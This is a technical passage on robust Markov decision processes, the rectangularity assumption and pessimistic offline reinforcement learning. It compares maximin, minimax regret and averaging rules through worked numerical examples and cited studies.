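The Hurwicz rule selects the short route whenever the weight on the best case is above 1/4.5, or about 0.22. Below that weight, it selects the same route as maximin.

Maximin chooses the long route, which scores at most 1 point more than the short route, when *p* is 0.5, and 3.5 points less when *p* is 0.95. The short route is better for every *p* above 0.6, which is more than three quarters of the range. If a blocked route meant a fall down the stairs and a loss of 100 points, all four rules would choose the long route. A designer therefore does not need maximin to get caution when the payoffs already reflect the danger.

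### The robust Bellman equation

With more than a few states, nobody can search the whole table of policies. Ordinary dynamic programming avoids the search by computing V(*s*), the highest expected return obtainable from state *s*, for all states together. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of the sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)].

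The robust version inserts a minimum. Let 𝒫(*s*, *a*) be the set of probability distributions over the next state that the designers consider possible after action *a* in state *s*. Then

V(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of the sum over *s′* of *p*(*s′*) × [r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)].

Iyengar derives it for a problem with a fixed number of steps, roughly as follows.

1. Divide the unknown transitions into *p*, which governs the next step, and the rest, which govern all later steps. The worst case is a minimum over both.
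2. The next reward depends only on *p*. If the choice of *p* puts no limits on the later transitions, the minimum over those transitions applies to the later rewards alone.
3. That inner minimum is the worst-case return from the next state onward. With the best continuation, it equals V(*s′*).
4. Only the current action and *p* remain to choose. The agent could randomize over actions, but an average of several actions' worst cases cannot exceed the largest of them, so a single action is enough.

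*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by starting with any estimates of V and repeatedly recomputing them from the right-hand side. Suppose an action leads to a good, a middling or a bad state, with current estimates of 10, 4 and 0. Their estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the uncertainty set allows up to 0.1 of probability to move between them. The ordinary expected value is 7.2. In the worst case, 0.1 moves from the good state to the bad one, and the value falls to 6.2. With an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the action scores 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.58. A second action has the same immediate reward and always leads to a state worth 6.5, so it scores 6.85. Robust value iteration therefore sets V(*s*) to 6.85 and picks the second action, whereas ordinary value iteration would pick the first, with a score of 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48.

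One sweep repeats this for every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the initial error remains after 50 sweeps. Each update applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, with the possible next states as the worlds.

The extra minimization takes little computation for well-chosen sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* uses sets that contain every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of the estimate. This reduces the inner problem to a search over one variable, and the paper claims robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar measured a larger increase for a related kind of set. With 500 states, value iteration took about 4.7 seconds without robustness and 8.8 with it. With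 2,000 states, it took 136 and 650 seconds.

### Rectangularity and its price

The second step of the derivation assumes that the choice of model for the next transition doesn't limit the choice for later ones. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, lets the worst case differ freely from one state and action to the next. Iyengar points out that the robust Bellman equation gives the true worst-case value only under this assumption.

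The robust Bellman equation can underestimate the worst-case return because it chooses the worst probabilities separately for each state. For example, a delivery drone flies east and back, and earns 10 points on each leg where it has a tailwind. The wind blows from the west with probability *p*, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise from the east. The drone therefore expects 10*p* points on the outward leg and 10(1 − *p*) on the return, which total 10 for every value of *p*. The robust Bellman equation uses *p* = 0.2 for the outward leg and *p* = 0.8 for the return, which gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

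If the drone could stay at the depot for a sure 5 points, the robust planner would keep it there, although flying is worth twice as much under every wind probability the engineers consider possible. This caution therefore adds no safety. On the engineers' set, the choice violates strong domination, an axiom that all four rules satisfy. The planner meets the axiom only on an enlarged set, which includes combinations of winds that the engineers did not consider possible.

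Iyengar gives a similar warning, adapted from economic work on recursive multiple priors. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and reveals first whether it is green, then its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. But rectangularity lets the mix differ between the two announcements, so the chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1.

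Rectangularity also lets the transition probabilities change each time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar thinks this may suit road traffic better than a fast data network, because road conditions can change before a vehicle returns to the same junction, whereas network conditions may not change between visits. Allowing these changes does not affect the worst case for a *stationary* policy, which treats every visit to a state alike, but it puts policies that learn at a disadvantage.

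An example from Grand-Clément has one decision state and two actions. In one possible world, action 1 always leads to a good state worth 1 point and action 2 to a bad state worth nothing. In the other world, the outcomes are reversed. After either state, the agent returns to the decision state and chooses again. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy is to toss a coin on every visit, which guarantees a return of about 2.37. If the agent instead tosses a coin only on the first visit, observes the result, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state, it is guaranteed about 4.29. But if the world can change between visits, the first observation doesn't help the agent choose later actions, and the best guarantee is again about 2.37.

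### Weaker forms of rectangularity

Researchers have tried to keep the convenience of the Bellman equation under a weaker assumption. The version above, in which the worst case can vary with state and action, is called (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity. Under *s-rectangularity*, which Wiesemann and colleagues studied in 2013, the transitions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but those for different states remain independent.

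Whether randomizing is useful depends on the type of rectangularity. In Grand-Clément's decision state, suppose action 1 leads to the good state with probability *p* and action 2 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. Under (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity, *p* can take a different value for each action, so the worst case is 0 for each action and for any mixture of them. Under *s*-rectangularity, the same *p* must apply to both actions, so choosing between them by a coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever *p* is. Rasouli and Saghafian explain the difference by imagining an opponent who picks the transition. If the opponent sees the agent's action first, randomizing cannot help. (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity therefore removes the benefit of mixing that the hedging axiom allows for.

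With convex *s*-rectangular sets, some stationary policy is always optimal, but *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that sometimes every optimal policy is randomized. In a two-state example of Grand-Clément's, all the inputs are simple fractions or whole numbers, yet the best policy takes one action with an irrational probability, √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Grand-Clément also wonders how one would explain to practitioners that a random number generator partly determines a decision such as a patient's treatment.

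Neither form helps the drone, because its two legs are different states. Other assumptions link states. *k*-rectangular sets allow limited dependence between states, and "lightning does not strike twice" sets let the transitions depart from the estimates in only a few places. If the estimate for the wind is *p* = 0.5 and only one leg may depart from it, the drone's worst case is 2 + 5 = 7, closer to the true 10. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds the transitions in all states from a few shared factors, on the grounds that rectangular sets are too conservative when the same causes act in many states. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a further variant, *d*-rectangularity, for large problems, where the learner describes states by numerical features.

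That paper belongs to *distributionally robust reinforcement learning*. In its usual form, the agent learns in a training environment and tries to maximize its worst-case return over all transition functions within some distance of that environment's. The rule is still maximin, but the radius of the set now describes how much the deployment environment may differ from the training environment, so more training data does not shrink it. The same name also covers problems where the transition function is random and its distribution is only partly known. In those problems, the minimum is over distributions over transition functions, which makes the rule maxmin expected utility.

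### Why not drop the assumption altogether?

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that without rectangularity, computing the worst case for even a single fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

Grand-Clément explains the difficulty with a problem in which the agent has no choices. The states are *n* cities, and the agent starts in its home city and earns 1 point whenever it is there. The uncertainty set contains every transition function that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each city sum to 1, as do the probabilities of leaving it. The worst case keeps the agent away from home as long as possible, but on average it must get back within *n* steps, so its expected discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The worst case equals this bound exactly when some route visits every city once before coming home. With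 a fast method for computing the worst case, one could therefore quickly determine whether such a route exists, which is known to be a hard problem.

Under shared uncertainty, the best action in a state can also depend on where the agent might have started. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that always starts in a particular state should take the safe action there, but one that is equally likely to start in either of two states should toss a coin to choose its action in that same state.

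Designers may be unable to compute the maximin policy for a realistic uncertainty set. Assuming rectangularity lets them compute one, but for a set that can be far too large.

### What robustness gains and costs in experiments

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. At a 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated model was right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few critical states, which may be why the loss was small. These figures favour robustness, but the worst case comes from the same kind of rectangular set that the robust policy was designed for, and the true transitions may never be that bad.

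Wiesemann's 2026 slides compare an ordinary and a robust policy when the model was wrong, against a baseline of 32.67 seconds per run. With estimation errors, the ordinary policy reached 4.68 seconds and the robust one 15.76. With errors in the form of the model, they reached 2.45 and 15.77 seconds. In both cases the robust policy recovered about 40% of the shortfall, which is a large gain, but it still reached only about half the baseline.

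Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show the drawback of conservatism more directly. In their test, an agent chose 100 times between two gambling machines. One paid out half the time, and all the agent's data came from that machine. The conservative agent subtracted a penalty from its expected reward in proportion to how much its learned models' predictions differed. The predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen machine, so with a large enough penalty the agent never tried it. An agent without the penalty, which maximized its average return over the learned models, tried the unseen machine and adapted to the results. It did slightly worse than the conservative agent when the unseen machine was the poorer one, and much better when it was the richer one.

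The outcomes are so lopsided because a short trial can lose far less than it can gain. Suppose an agent plays the unseen machine ten times and stays with it only if it pays more than five times. The agent loses 5 points if the machine never pays, but finishes with 100 points instead of 50 if it always pays. Maximin rejects the trial because of the possible 5-point loss, while minimax regret accepts it because refusing could mean missing out on 50 points.

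Ni and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 33 benchmark datasets. Their averaging method performed about as well overall as the leading conservative ones and set new records on seven datasets. It was strongest on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. The benchmarks are simulated tasks scored by return, so they are better evidence about lost performance than about the rare disasters that robustness is meant to prevent.

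### When ties and badly drawn sets become dangerous

Maximin's violation of strict dominance is a serious safety problem when the set of transition models includes one in which nothing the agent does can help. In other cases it may look harmless, since policies that tie have the same guaranteed minimum.

Suppose a lift cable may already be broken. If it is, the robot's load falls whatever the robot does, and the return is −100. If the cable is sound, a careful policy returns 4 and a reckless one returns −90. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both have a worst case of −100. It would rank the reckless policy higher if that policy did slightly better with a broken cable, say −99.9. Laplace and minimax regret both rank the careful policy higher in either case. Minimax regret does so because it is shift-invariant, which means that an unavoidable loss adds nothing to any policy's regret.

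The robust Bellman equation offers partial protection because it picks the action with the best worst-case outcome in every state, including states that never occur in the worst case. If the robot can inspect the cable before it chooses, it will act carefully once it sees that the cable is sound. The danger remains for choices it must make before it knows the cable's condition.

The learning example produces a milder tie if we add a third world in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. Every policy earns about 2.37 in that world, so the policy that learns and the policy that tosses a coin forever now have the same worst case. Maximin therefore ranks the two equally, although the learning policy does far better in the other two worlds.

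The choice also depends on how the uncertainty set is constructed. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval can represent statistical error poorly and produce very conservative policies. With ten equally likely next states and a margin of 0.05 on each probability, the worst case moves a quarter of the total probability from the best five states to the worst five. All ten estimates would rarely be wrong by the full margin in the most harmful direction.

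More data-driven sets can depend on how the designer lists the models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its models of the world by their probability given the data, takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen share, and applies maximin to those. Suppose the share is 75% and three models have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The set contains the first two. If the designer instead lists the 30% model as two identical copies of 15% each, the 20% model ranks second and enters the set, where it can change the policy that maximin chooses. This way of choosing the set therefore violates split invariance, even though maximin satisfies it once the set is fixed.

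### Smaller sets and softer objectives

The simplest reply to these objections is to use a smaller set of models. Cohen and Hutter's share controls how pessimistic the agent is, and they cite an earlier finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In the courier example, raising the lowest possible value of *p* from 0.5 to 0.65 makes maximin choose the short route, whose worst case is then 6.5. Removing the broken-cable world likewise makes it choose the careful policy. But the guarantee no longer covers the worlds left out, so it matters whether the designers removed them because the agent cannot affect the outcome there or because including them made the results look bad.

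A smaller set also requires knowledge that the designers may not have. Cohen and Hutter object that robust Markov decision processes assume the transitions are roughly known everywhere, so someone must already have observed the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. Their own agent can defer to a human mentor. They prove that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will with high probability never itself cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, though in general their method requires too much computation to be practical.

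*Soft-robust* objectives replace the set's sharp boundary with a gradual one. One version allows every transition function but adds a penalty term that reduces the effect of implausible ones. For the courier, the short route's score could be the minimum over *p* of 10*p* + *c*(*p* − 0.725)², where 0.725 is the best estimate. With *c* = 50 the minimum is 6.75, so the short route wins, but with *c* = 10 it is 4.75, and the long route wins. Unlike plain maximin, this method takes into account how well each transition function fits the data, but the designer still has to choose *c*.

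Another version scores each policy by a weighted mix of its average and its worst case. The short route wins if the weight on the average is above about 0.44. With any positive weight on the average, the careful policy wins in the lift example, and the rule satisfies strict dominance as long as every world has positive probability. But the designer must supply those probabilities, and if they are equal, the rule again violates split invariance.

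*Percentile* objectives maximize the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability. If all values of *p* are equally likely, the short route earns at least 5.45 with 90% probability and at least 6.125 with 75% probability, so it ranks below the long route at the 90% level but above it at the 75% level. Percentile objectives are less conservative than maximin, but they don't account for how low returns are in the remaining cases. At the 90% level, two policies can rank equally even if one earns 0 in the worst tenth of worlds and the other earns −1,000. For a system that could do serious damage, this is a worse flaw than excessive caution.

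*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) lists work on percentiles, the largest regret and weighted averages over several complete models. These problems are NP-hard, and exact methods for solving them need heavy computation. Even maximizing a plain average over a few models is therefore harder, in general, than maximin over a well-chosen rectangular set of infinitely many models. Maximin may be popular in this field partly because it is easier to compute, which is not evidence that it is the safer rule.

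## Pessimistic offline learning: maximin over what the data allow

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed log of past experience, without trying anything new before deployment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as natural uses. Nobody has an accurate simulator of patients, students or customers, and experimenting on them can do harm, but records of past decisions already exist. Designers usually cannot choose which actions those records cover, so the log largely determines the uncertainty set, which they would choose themselves in a robust Markov decision process.

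### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose a log records the rewards from two delivery routes. Route A was taken 100 times and earned 5 points on average, while route B was taken 4 times and earned 7 on average. A learner that maximizes the estimated reward takes route B. But if the reward for a single trip has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 0.4 for A's average and 2 for B's, so B's higher average may well be due to chance.

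Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider actions whose estimated values equal their true values plus random noise, with more noise for rarer actions. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours actions whose noise happened to be positive. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse with more actions. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the log contains one trial of each, with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. In a task with many steps, overestimating a state's value also inflates the estimates for the states that lead to it.

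Jin and colleagues divide the shortfall of an offline policy into three parts. The first comes from this selection of lucky errors, and pessimism can remove it. The second comes from errors in valuing the optimal policy's actions, and no algorithm can remove it. The third comes from not taking the highest-valued action, and it is never positive for a learner that always takes that action.

### Pessimistic value iteration

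Their algorithm needs an error margin Γ(*s*, *a*) for every state and action, wide enough that all the margins hold at once with high probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the task has a fixed number of steps. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. For each state and action at the current step, use the log to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
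3. Subtract Γ(*s*, *a*). Raise negative results to 0, and lower any result that exceeds the number of steps left.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the state's value, and move to the previous step.

When there are few states, Γ can be proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts Γ, whereas algorithms for online exploration add a similar term as a bonus to make the agent try unfamiliar actions.

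When the margins hold, the new policy's value is below the optimal policy's by at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. The proof has three steps. First, the new policy's true value is at least its computed value, because every penalty is at least as large as the possible overestimate. Second, that computed value is at least the optimal policy's penalized value. Third, the optimal policy's penalized value is below its true value by at most 2Γ per step, with one Γ for the estimation error and one for the penalty. Margins off the optimal policy's path do not affect the bound, however large they are.

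### Lower confidence bounds as maximin

With a margin of two standard errors, route A is worth between 4.2 and 5.8 points and route B between 3 and 11. Suppose every pair of values in those ranges is a possible world. A is worth 4.2 in its worst world and B is worth 3 in its worst, so picking the route with the highest lower confidence bound is the same as applying maximin to this set, and both lead to A. Minimax regret and Laplace lead to B, as does Hurwicz unless it puts most of the weight (more than about 0.81) on the worst case.

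| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst value) | 4.2 | 3 | A |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 6.8 | 2.8 | B |
| Laplace (average) | 5 | 7 | B |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.3 on the best case | 4.68 | 5.4 | B |

With two options and symmetric margins, minimax regret always picks the option with the higher midpoint, as plain maximization does. This is because A's largest regret is B's upper limit minus A's lower limit, and B's is A's upper limit minus B's lower limit. Jiang and Xie draw a case in which two actions tie under minimax regret but not under maximin. With ranges of 4 to 6 and 2 to 8, for instance, each action has a largest regret of 4, and choosing between them by coin toss reduces the largest expected regret to 2. Maximin takes the first action because its lower limit is higher.

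The same reasoning works for whole policies. Let W be the set of worlds compatible with the log at some confidence level. The minimum of J(π, *w*) over W is a lower confidence bound on the return of π, and the policy with the highest bound is the maximin choice. Conversely, given a lower bound for each policy, let W contain the worlds in which every policy earns at least its bound. If each policy earns exactly its bound in some world of W, ranking policies by their bounds is the same as ranking them by maximin over W.

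For large problems, Jiang and Xie build such a set from Q-functions, which give the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, so they keep every candidate whose estimated violation of that equation, averaged over the log, is small enough. They score each policy by the lowest return that any remaining candidate predicts for it.

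Scoring every policy this way would take far too long. A faster algorithm, PSPI, starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, it finds the candidate that predicts the lowest return for the current policy, then makes the policy more likely to choose actions with high values under that candidate. After many rounds, it has a list of policies, and it draws one at random at the start of each run.

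Pessimistic value iteration is more cautious than whole-policy pessimism because it subtracts a separate penalty at every state and action, as though all the errors could be at their worst together, which is the rectangularity assumption again. Suppose a policy takes 100 steps and the estimate at each step has an independent error with a margin of 0.1. The penalties reduce the policy's score by 10 points, but a margin for the total would be only 0.1 × √100 = 1 point. Per-state penalties also can't account for errors that cancel, as they did for the drone that flew out and back in the same wind, whereas whole-policy pessimism can.

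### What each family treats as possible

Practical methods rarely compute a confidence interval. Ni and colleagues worked out which uncertainty sets several of them imply.

| Family | Examples | Worlds treated as possible |
|---|---|---|
| In-support backups | BCQ, BEAR, IQL | Logged actions behave exactly as in the log; any other action can earn the lowest possible reward forever |
| Adversarial models | RAMBO, ARMOR | Models that differ from the logged frequencies by at most a fixed amount, averaged over the log |
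| Uncertainty penalties | MOPO, MOBILE | All models, with a cost for implausible ones |
| Conservative Q-learning | CQL | No set derived |

In-support methods update the value of a state using only actions that the log contains there. Ni and colleagues prove that this is maximin over the set in the first row. An unlogged action leads to an artificial state that the agent never leaves, with any reward between −*r* and *r* at each step, so its worst value is −*r*/(1 − γ). With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100. The set contains no doubt at all about logged actions, even those that appear only once. A single lucky trial of a bad action therefore counts as its true reward, so the set may exclude the real world exactly where data are thinnest. (BCQ also mixes several value estimates by a version of the Hurwicz rule, which is a separate source of caution.)

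Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up the values of logged actions. In a one-step problem, let *p*(*a*) be an action's share of the log, *m*(*a*) its average logged reward and π(*a*) its probability under the policy. A simple version of the method chooses the values *f*(*a*) that minimize

½ × sum of *p*(*a*)(*f*(*a*) − *m*(*a*))² + *c* × sum of (π(*a*) − *p*(*a*))*f*(*a*).

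Setting the derivative to zero gives *f*(*a*) = *m*(*a*) − *c*(π(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1). For a policy that takes each delivery route half the time, *c* = 0.5 lowers the policy's average value from 6 to 3.12, which is pessimistic, but it does so by lowering route B from 7 to 1 while raising route A from 5 to 5.24. The penalty also depends only on proportions, so a log ten thousand times as long with the same share of each route would give the same values, whereas a confidence interval would become far narrower. The method is therefore hard to describe as maximin over what the data allow, at least with a fixed *c*.

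Theory has lagged behind the method's popularity. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) describe their result in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* as the method's first guarantee for problems too large for a table of values. The guarantee applies when the objective itself includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

Adversarial methods train a model of the environment to make the policy perform poorly while still fitting the logged data. RAMBO lowers the policy's predicted return, while ARMOR lowers the difference between its return and that of a reference policy. A loss that both policies suffer in some world cancels out, so ARMOR's comparison is shift-invariant, like regret. The reference policy scores 0 against itself in every world, so the policy that ARMOR's objective selects is at least as good as the reference whenever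 the set of worlds contains the true one. The protection therefore depends on how good the reference is. In the earlier lift example, if the reference is the careful policy, the objective rejects the reckless one even if it does slightly better when the cable is broken. If the reference is the reckless policy, the objective keeps it, because the careful policy does slightly worse when the cable is broken.

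Uncertainty-penalized methods subtract a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from each imagined reward. Ni and colleagues connect this to soft-robust objectives. If an adversary can change the next-state distribution but incurs a penalty of α per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst value of that step is −α log E[exp(−V/α)], where V is the value of the next state. For large α, this is close to the average of V minus its variance divided by 2α. When the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and α = 25, both formulas give about 4.5, compared with a plain average of 5. The formula matches many of these methods only loosely, because its variance comes from randomness in the environment, while they penalize disagreement between learned models, which also reflects missing data.

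### Covering one good policy

The main theoretical argument for pessimism concerns coverage, or how well the log represents what a policy does. For a policy π, the coverage ratio of a state-action pair is the fraction of time π spends on that pair divided by the pair's share of the log, and C(π) is the largest such ratio over all pairs. If π spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 5% of the log, C(π) is at least 4. If π visits a pair that is missing from the log, C(π) is infinite.

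Jiang and Xie compare two guarantees for *n* logged transitions. Without pessimism, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/*n*), where C is the value for the worst-covered policy the learner might choose. With pessimism, C is the value for the policy the learner is compared with. If the best policy has a C of 4 and some other candidate has 400, the pessimistic learner needs a hundredth of the data for the same bound. The gap can be much larger. In a branching task with two actions and 20 steps, every sequence of actions is a different policy, so the worst C is at least 2²⁰, about a million, for any log.

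Theorists call this *single-policy coverage*. If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the learner still does nearly as well as any good policy the log does cover. The learner can also do better than the people who produced the log, by following their good decisions and dropping their bad ones.

Coverage is not always enough when the learner represents only the values of optimal play. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two first actions. One gives slightly more reward on average, by Δ, and leads to a state where a logged action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the logged action gives 0, while two actions missing from the log give 1 and −2, in an unknown order. Both states have an *optimal* value of 1, so a learner that knows all the optimal values can distinguish the first actions only by the difference Δ. If it picks the wrong one and then plays safe by taking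 the logged action, it loses more than 1 point of reward. When there are very many intermediate states, avoiding this takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 for Δ = 0.01, even though the log covers the best policy well.

### Two orders of pessimism

The same difficulty leads some methods to apply pessimism in a different order. Ordinary maximin, which Liu and colleagues call *policy-centric* pessimism, starts from each policy's worst world. *Value-centric* pessimism first finds the world in which even the best policy earns least, then chooses the best policy for that world. Methods that learn only optimal values tend to use value-centric pessimism because they cannot compute what an arbitrary policy would earn in each world.

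The order makes no difference for the delivery routes, because both routes are at their lower limits in the least favourable world, and A is best there. The two principles can select different actions when the payoffs of those actions are linked across worlds, as in this example from Liu and colleagues, with Δ set to 0.01.

| Action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 |

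Policy-centric pessimism compares the worst cases of x and y, 0.49 and 0, and picks x. Value-centric pessimism compares the best results in worlds 1 and 2, 1 and 0.51, selects world 2 because its best result is lower, and picks y, which achieves that result. Compared with the best choice in each world, x loses 0.02 if world 2 is the true one, while y loses 1 if world 1 is.

All four standard rules choose x here, so value-centric pessimism is not a version of any of them. It breaks both menu independence and shift invariance, whereas maximin and minimax regret each break only one. Adding an action with payoffs (0, 2) makes world 1 the less favourable world and switches the choice from y to x, although the rule never chooses the new action. Adding 1 point to every payoff in world 2 has the same effect.

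Maximin looks worse once the agent may randomize. A fair coin toss between x and y earns 0.5 in both worlds, which beats x's worst case of 0.49. The exact maximin policy is therefore to toss the coin, which gives up 0.5 in world 1 to gain 0.01 in world 2. This problem does not arise in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which is limited to single actions.

Their replacement rule starts from regret. It chooses a random mixture of policies to minimize the largest value, over the possible worlds *w*, of

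expected regret in *w* − *c* × D(*w*).

D(*w*) measures how far the remaining candidate value functions conflict with world *w* along that world's best policy. D tends to be large when the log barely covers a world's best policy, so that world has less influence on the choice. If D is the squared difference in predicted reward, it is the same in both worlds of the example above. The rule then reduces to minimax regret with randomization and picks x about 98% of the time, with a largest expected regret just under 0.02. That is much better than the coin toss, but a 2% chance of y may still be too high if its payoff of 0 stands for a serious accident.

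Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with three actions. Actions x and y each give a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and z gives 0.99 in both. Value-centric pessimism picks x or y and may get 0, while the new rule picks z. Maximin, Laplace and ordinary minimax regret also pick z, so the example is evidence against value-centric pessimism but not evidence that the new rule is better than those three.

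### Is pessimism the best rule for a fixed log?

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm is minimax optimal for a class of problems with linear structure, up to factors that depend on the problem's size. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this kind of optimality does not single out pessimism. They study one-step problems in which each action *i* appears *n*ᵢ times in the log, and they score actions by

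average logged reward + *b*/√*n*ᵢ.

A negative *b* gives the pessimistic rule, a positive *b* gives an optimistic one, and *b* = 0 gives plain maximization. For any *b* in a suitable range, the worst-case expected regret over all problems with the same counts is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest achievable. "Minimax" here refers to regret, as in Savage's rule, although the pessimistic index itself is maximin.

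For example, say one action is worth exactly 0.5, and another appears 25 times in the data with a standard deviation of 1, so its average has a standard error of 0.2. With a margin of 0.4, the pessimistic rule takes the uncertain action only if its average is above 0.9, and the optimistic rule takes it whenever its average is above 0.1. Both rules have a largest expected regret of about 0.21, which the pessimistic rule incurs when the uncertain action is worth more than 0.5 and the optimistic rule when it is worth less. For plain maximization, the largest expected regret is about 0.03. The logarithmic factor in the theorem can hide a difference of this size.

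The theorem also gives very little information about any of the three rules when some actions hardly ever appear in the log, which is where safety matters most. Its upper bound on regret depends on how many times the rarest action was tried. With two actions and 100 trials of the rarer one, the bound is about 1.3, but average rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no rule could have a regret above 1.

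Which rule does better depends on who produced the log. The pessimist does better when the log covers some good actions and no bad ones, because it picks a good one while the optimist picks an untried bad one. The optimist does better when the log covers only bad actions, because the pessimist picks one of those. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. They also proved that if the log covers a random half of ten actions well, pessimism has the better regret bound with a probability of at least 99.6%. This result supports pessimism, but it averages over logs as though all were equally likely, which is closer to Laplace's reasoning than to maximin.

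Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule has many times less regret, and that this ratio grows without limit as the log gets longer. They then propose dividing the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action, so that failures count most when the log has plenty of data on that action. Under this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. A hospital has a reason to accept this weighting if its records mostly show good treatment, but not if they show random or incompetent treatment.

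### Averaging over the models instead

NEUBAY, the averaging method that Ni and colleagues compared with conservative methods, applies the Laplace rule to learned models. It trains 100 models of the environment on the logged data and weights them equally.

Without a penalty, a method needs another way to control overestimated values. NEUBAY uses long imagined runs, often 64 to 512 steps, so that each run's score depends more on predicted rewards and less on a value estimate at the end. It stops a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. Lowering this threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, which stops runs earlier, reduced the average score on the main locomotion benchmark from 80.1 to 22.5.

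Scores on these benchmarks run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is close to the best rival on the first benchmark but far behind on the last. It is weakest on medium-quality data with narrow coverage, where it ranked among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. It does relatively well on low-quality data, which fits the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, since pessimism helps least when the log contains little good behaviour.

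The fairest test adds a penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest one reduced the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. On NeoRL, the largest penalty reduced the average from 64.7 to 42.5. But a penalty helped on some individual datasets. In one task with a hopping robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied by dataset, so neither averaging nor a fixed amount of pessimism works best on all of them.

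For these comparisons, Ni and colleagues followed common practice in the field and tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment. A hospital or car maker using offline learning wants to avoid such trials for safety reasons. Results also varied widely between training runs. On one random-data task, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties in safety-critical uses.

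### When the log is the hazard

Pessimism about missing data prevents accidents caused by overrating untried actions. If no one in the data drives through a barrier, a pessimistic agent will not try it just because a badly fitted value function rates it highly. Plain maximization lacks this protection, and averaging over the learned models provides it only if enough of them predict the harm.

Pessimism treats unfamiliar actions as bad, but the safe action may be an unfamiliar one. Suppose a car's log contains a situation in which every recorded driver had a minor collision, which costs 1 point and ends the trip, and none braked hard. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an in-support method values the collision at −1 and the untried emergency stop at −100, so it chooses the collision. The single-policy guarantee does not help, because it only ensures results close to those of policies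 the log covers.

In states that never appear in the log, every action has the same worst-case value, so maximin is indifferent between them. This is its violation of strict dominance, and here the choice could matter a great deal. Cohen and Hutter's agent can defer such decisions to a human mentor. A standard offline policy must still choose an action, and its choice depends on how its neural network extrapolates.

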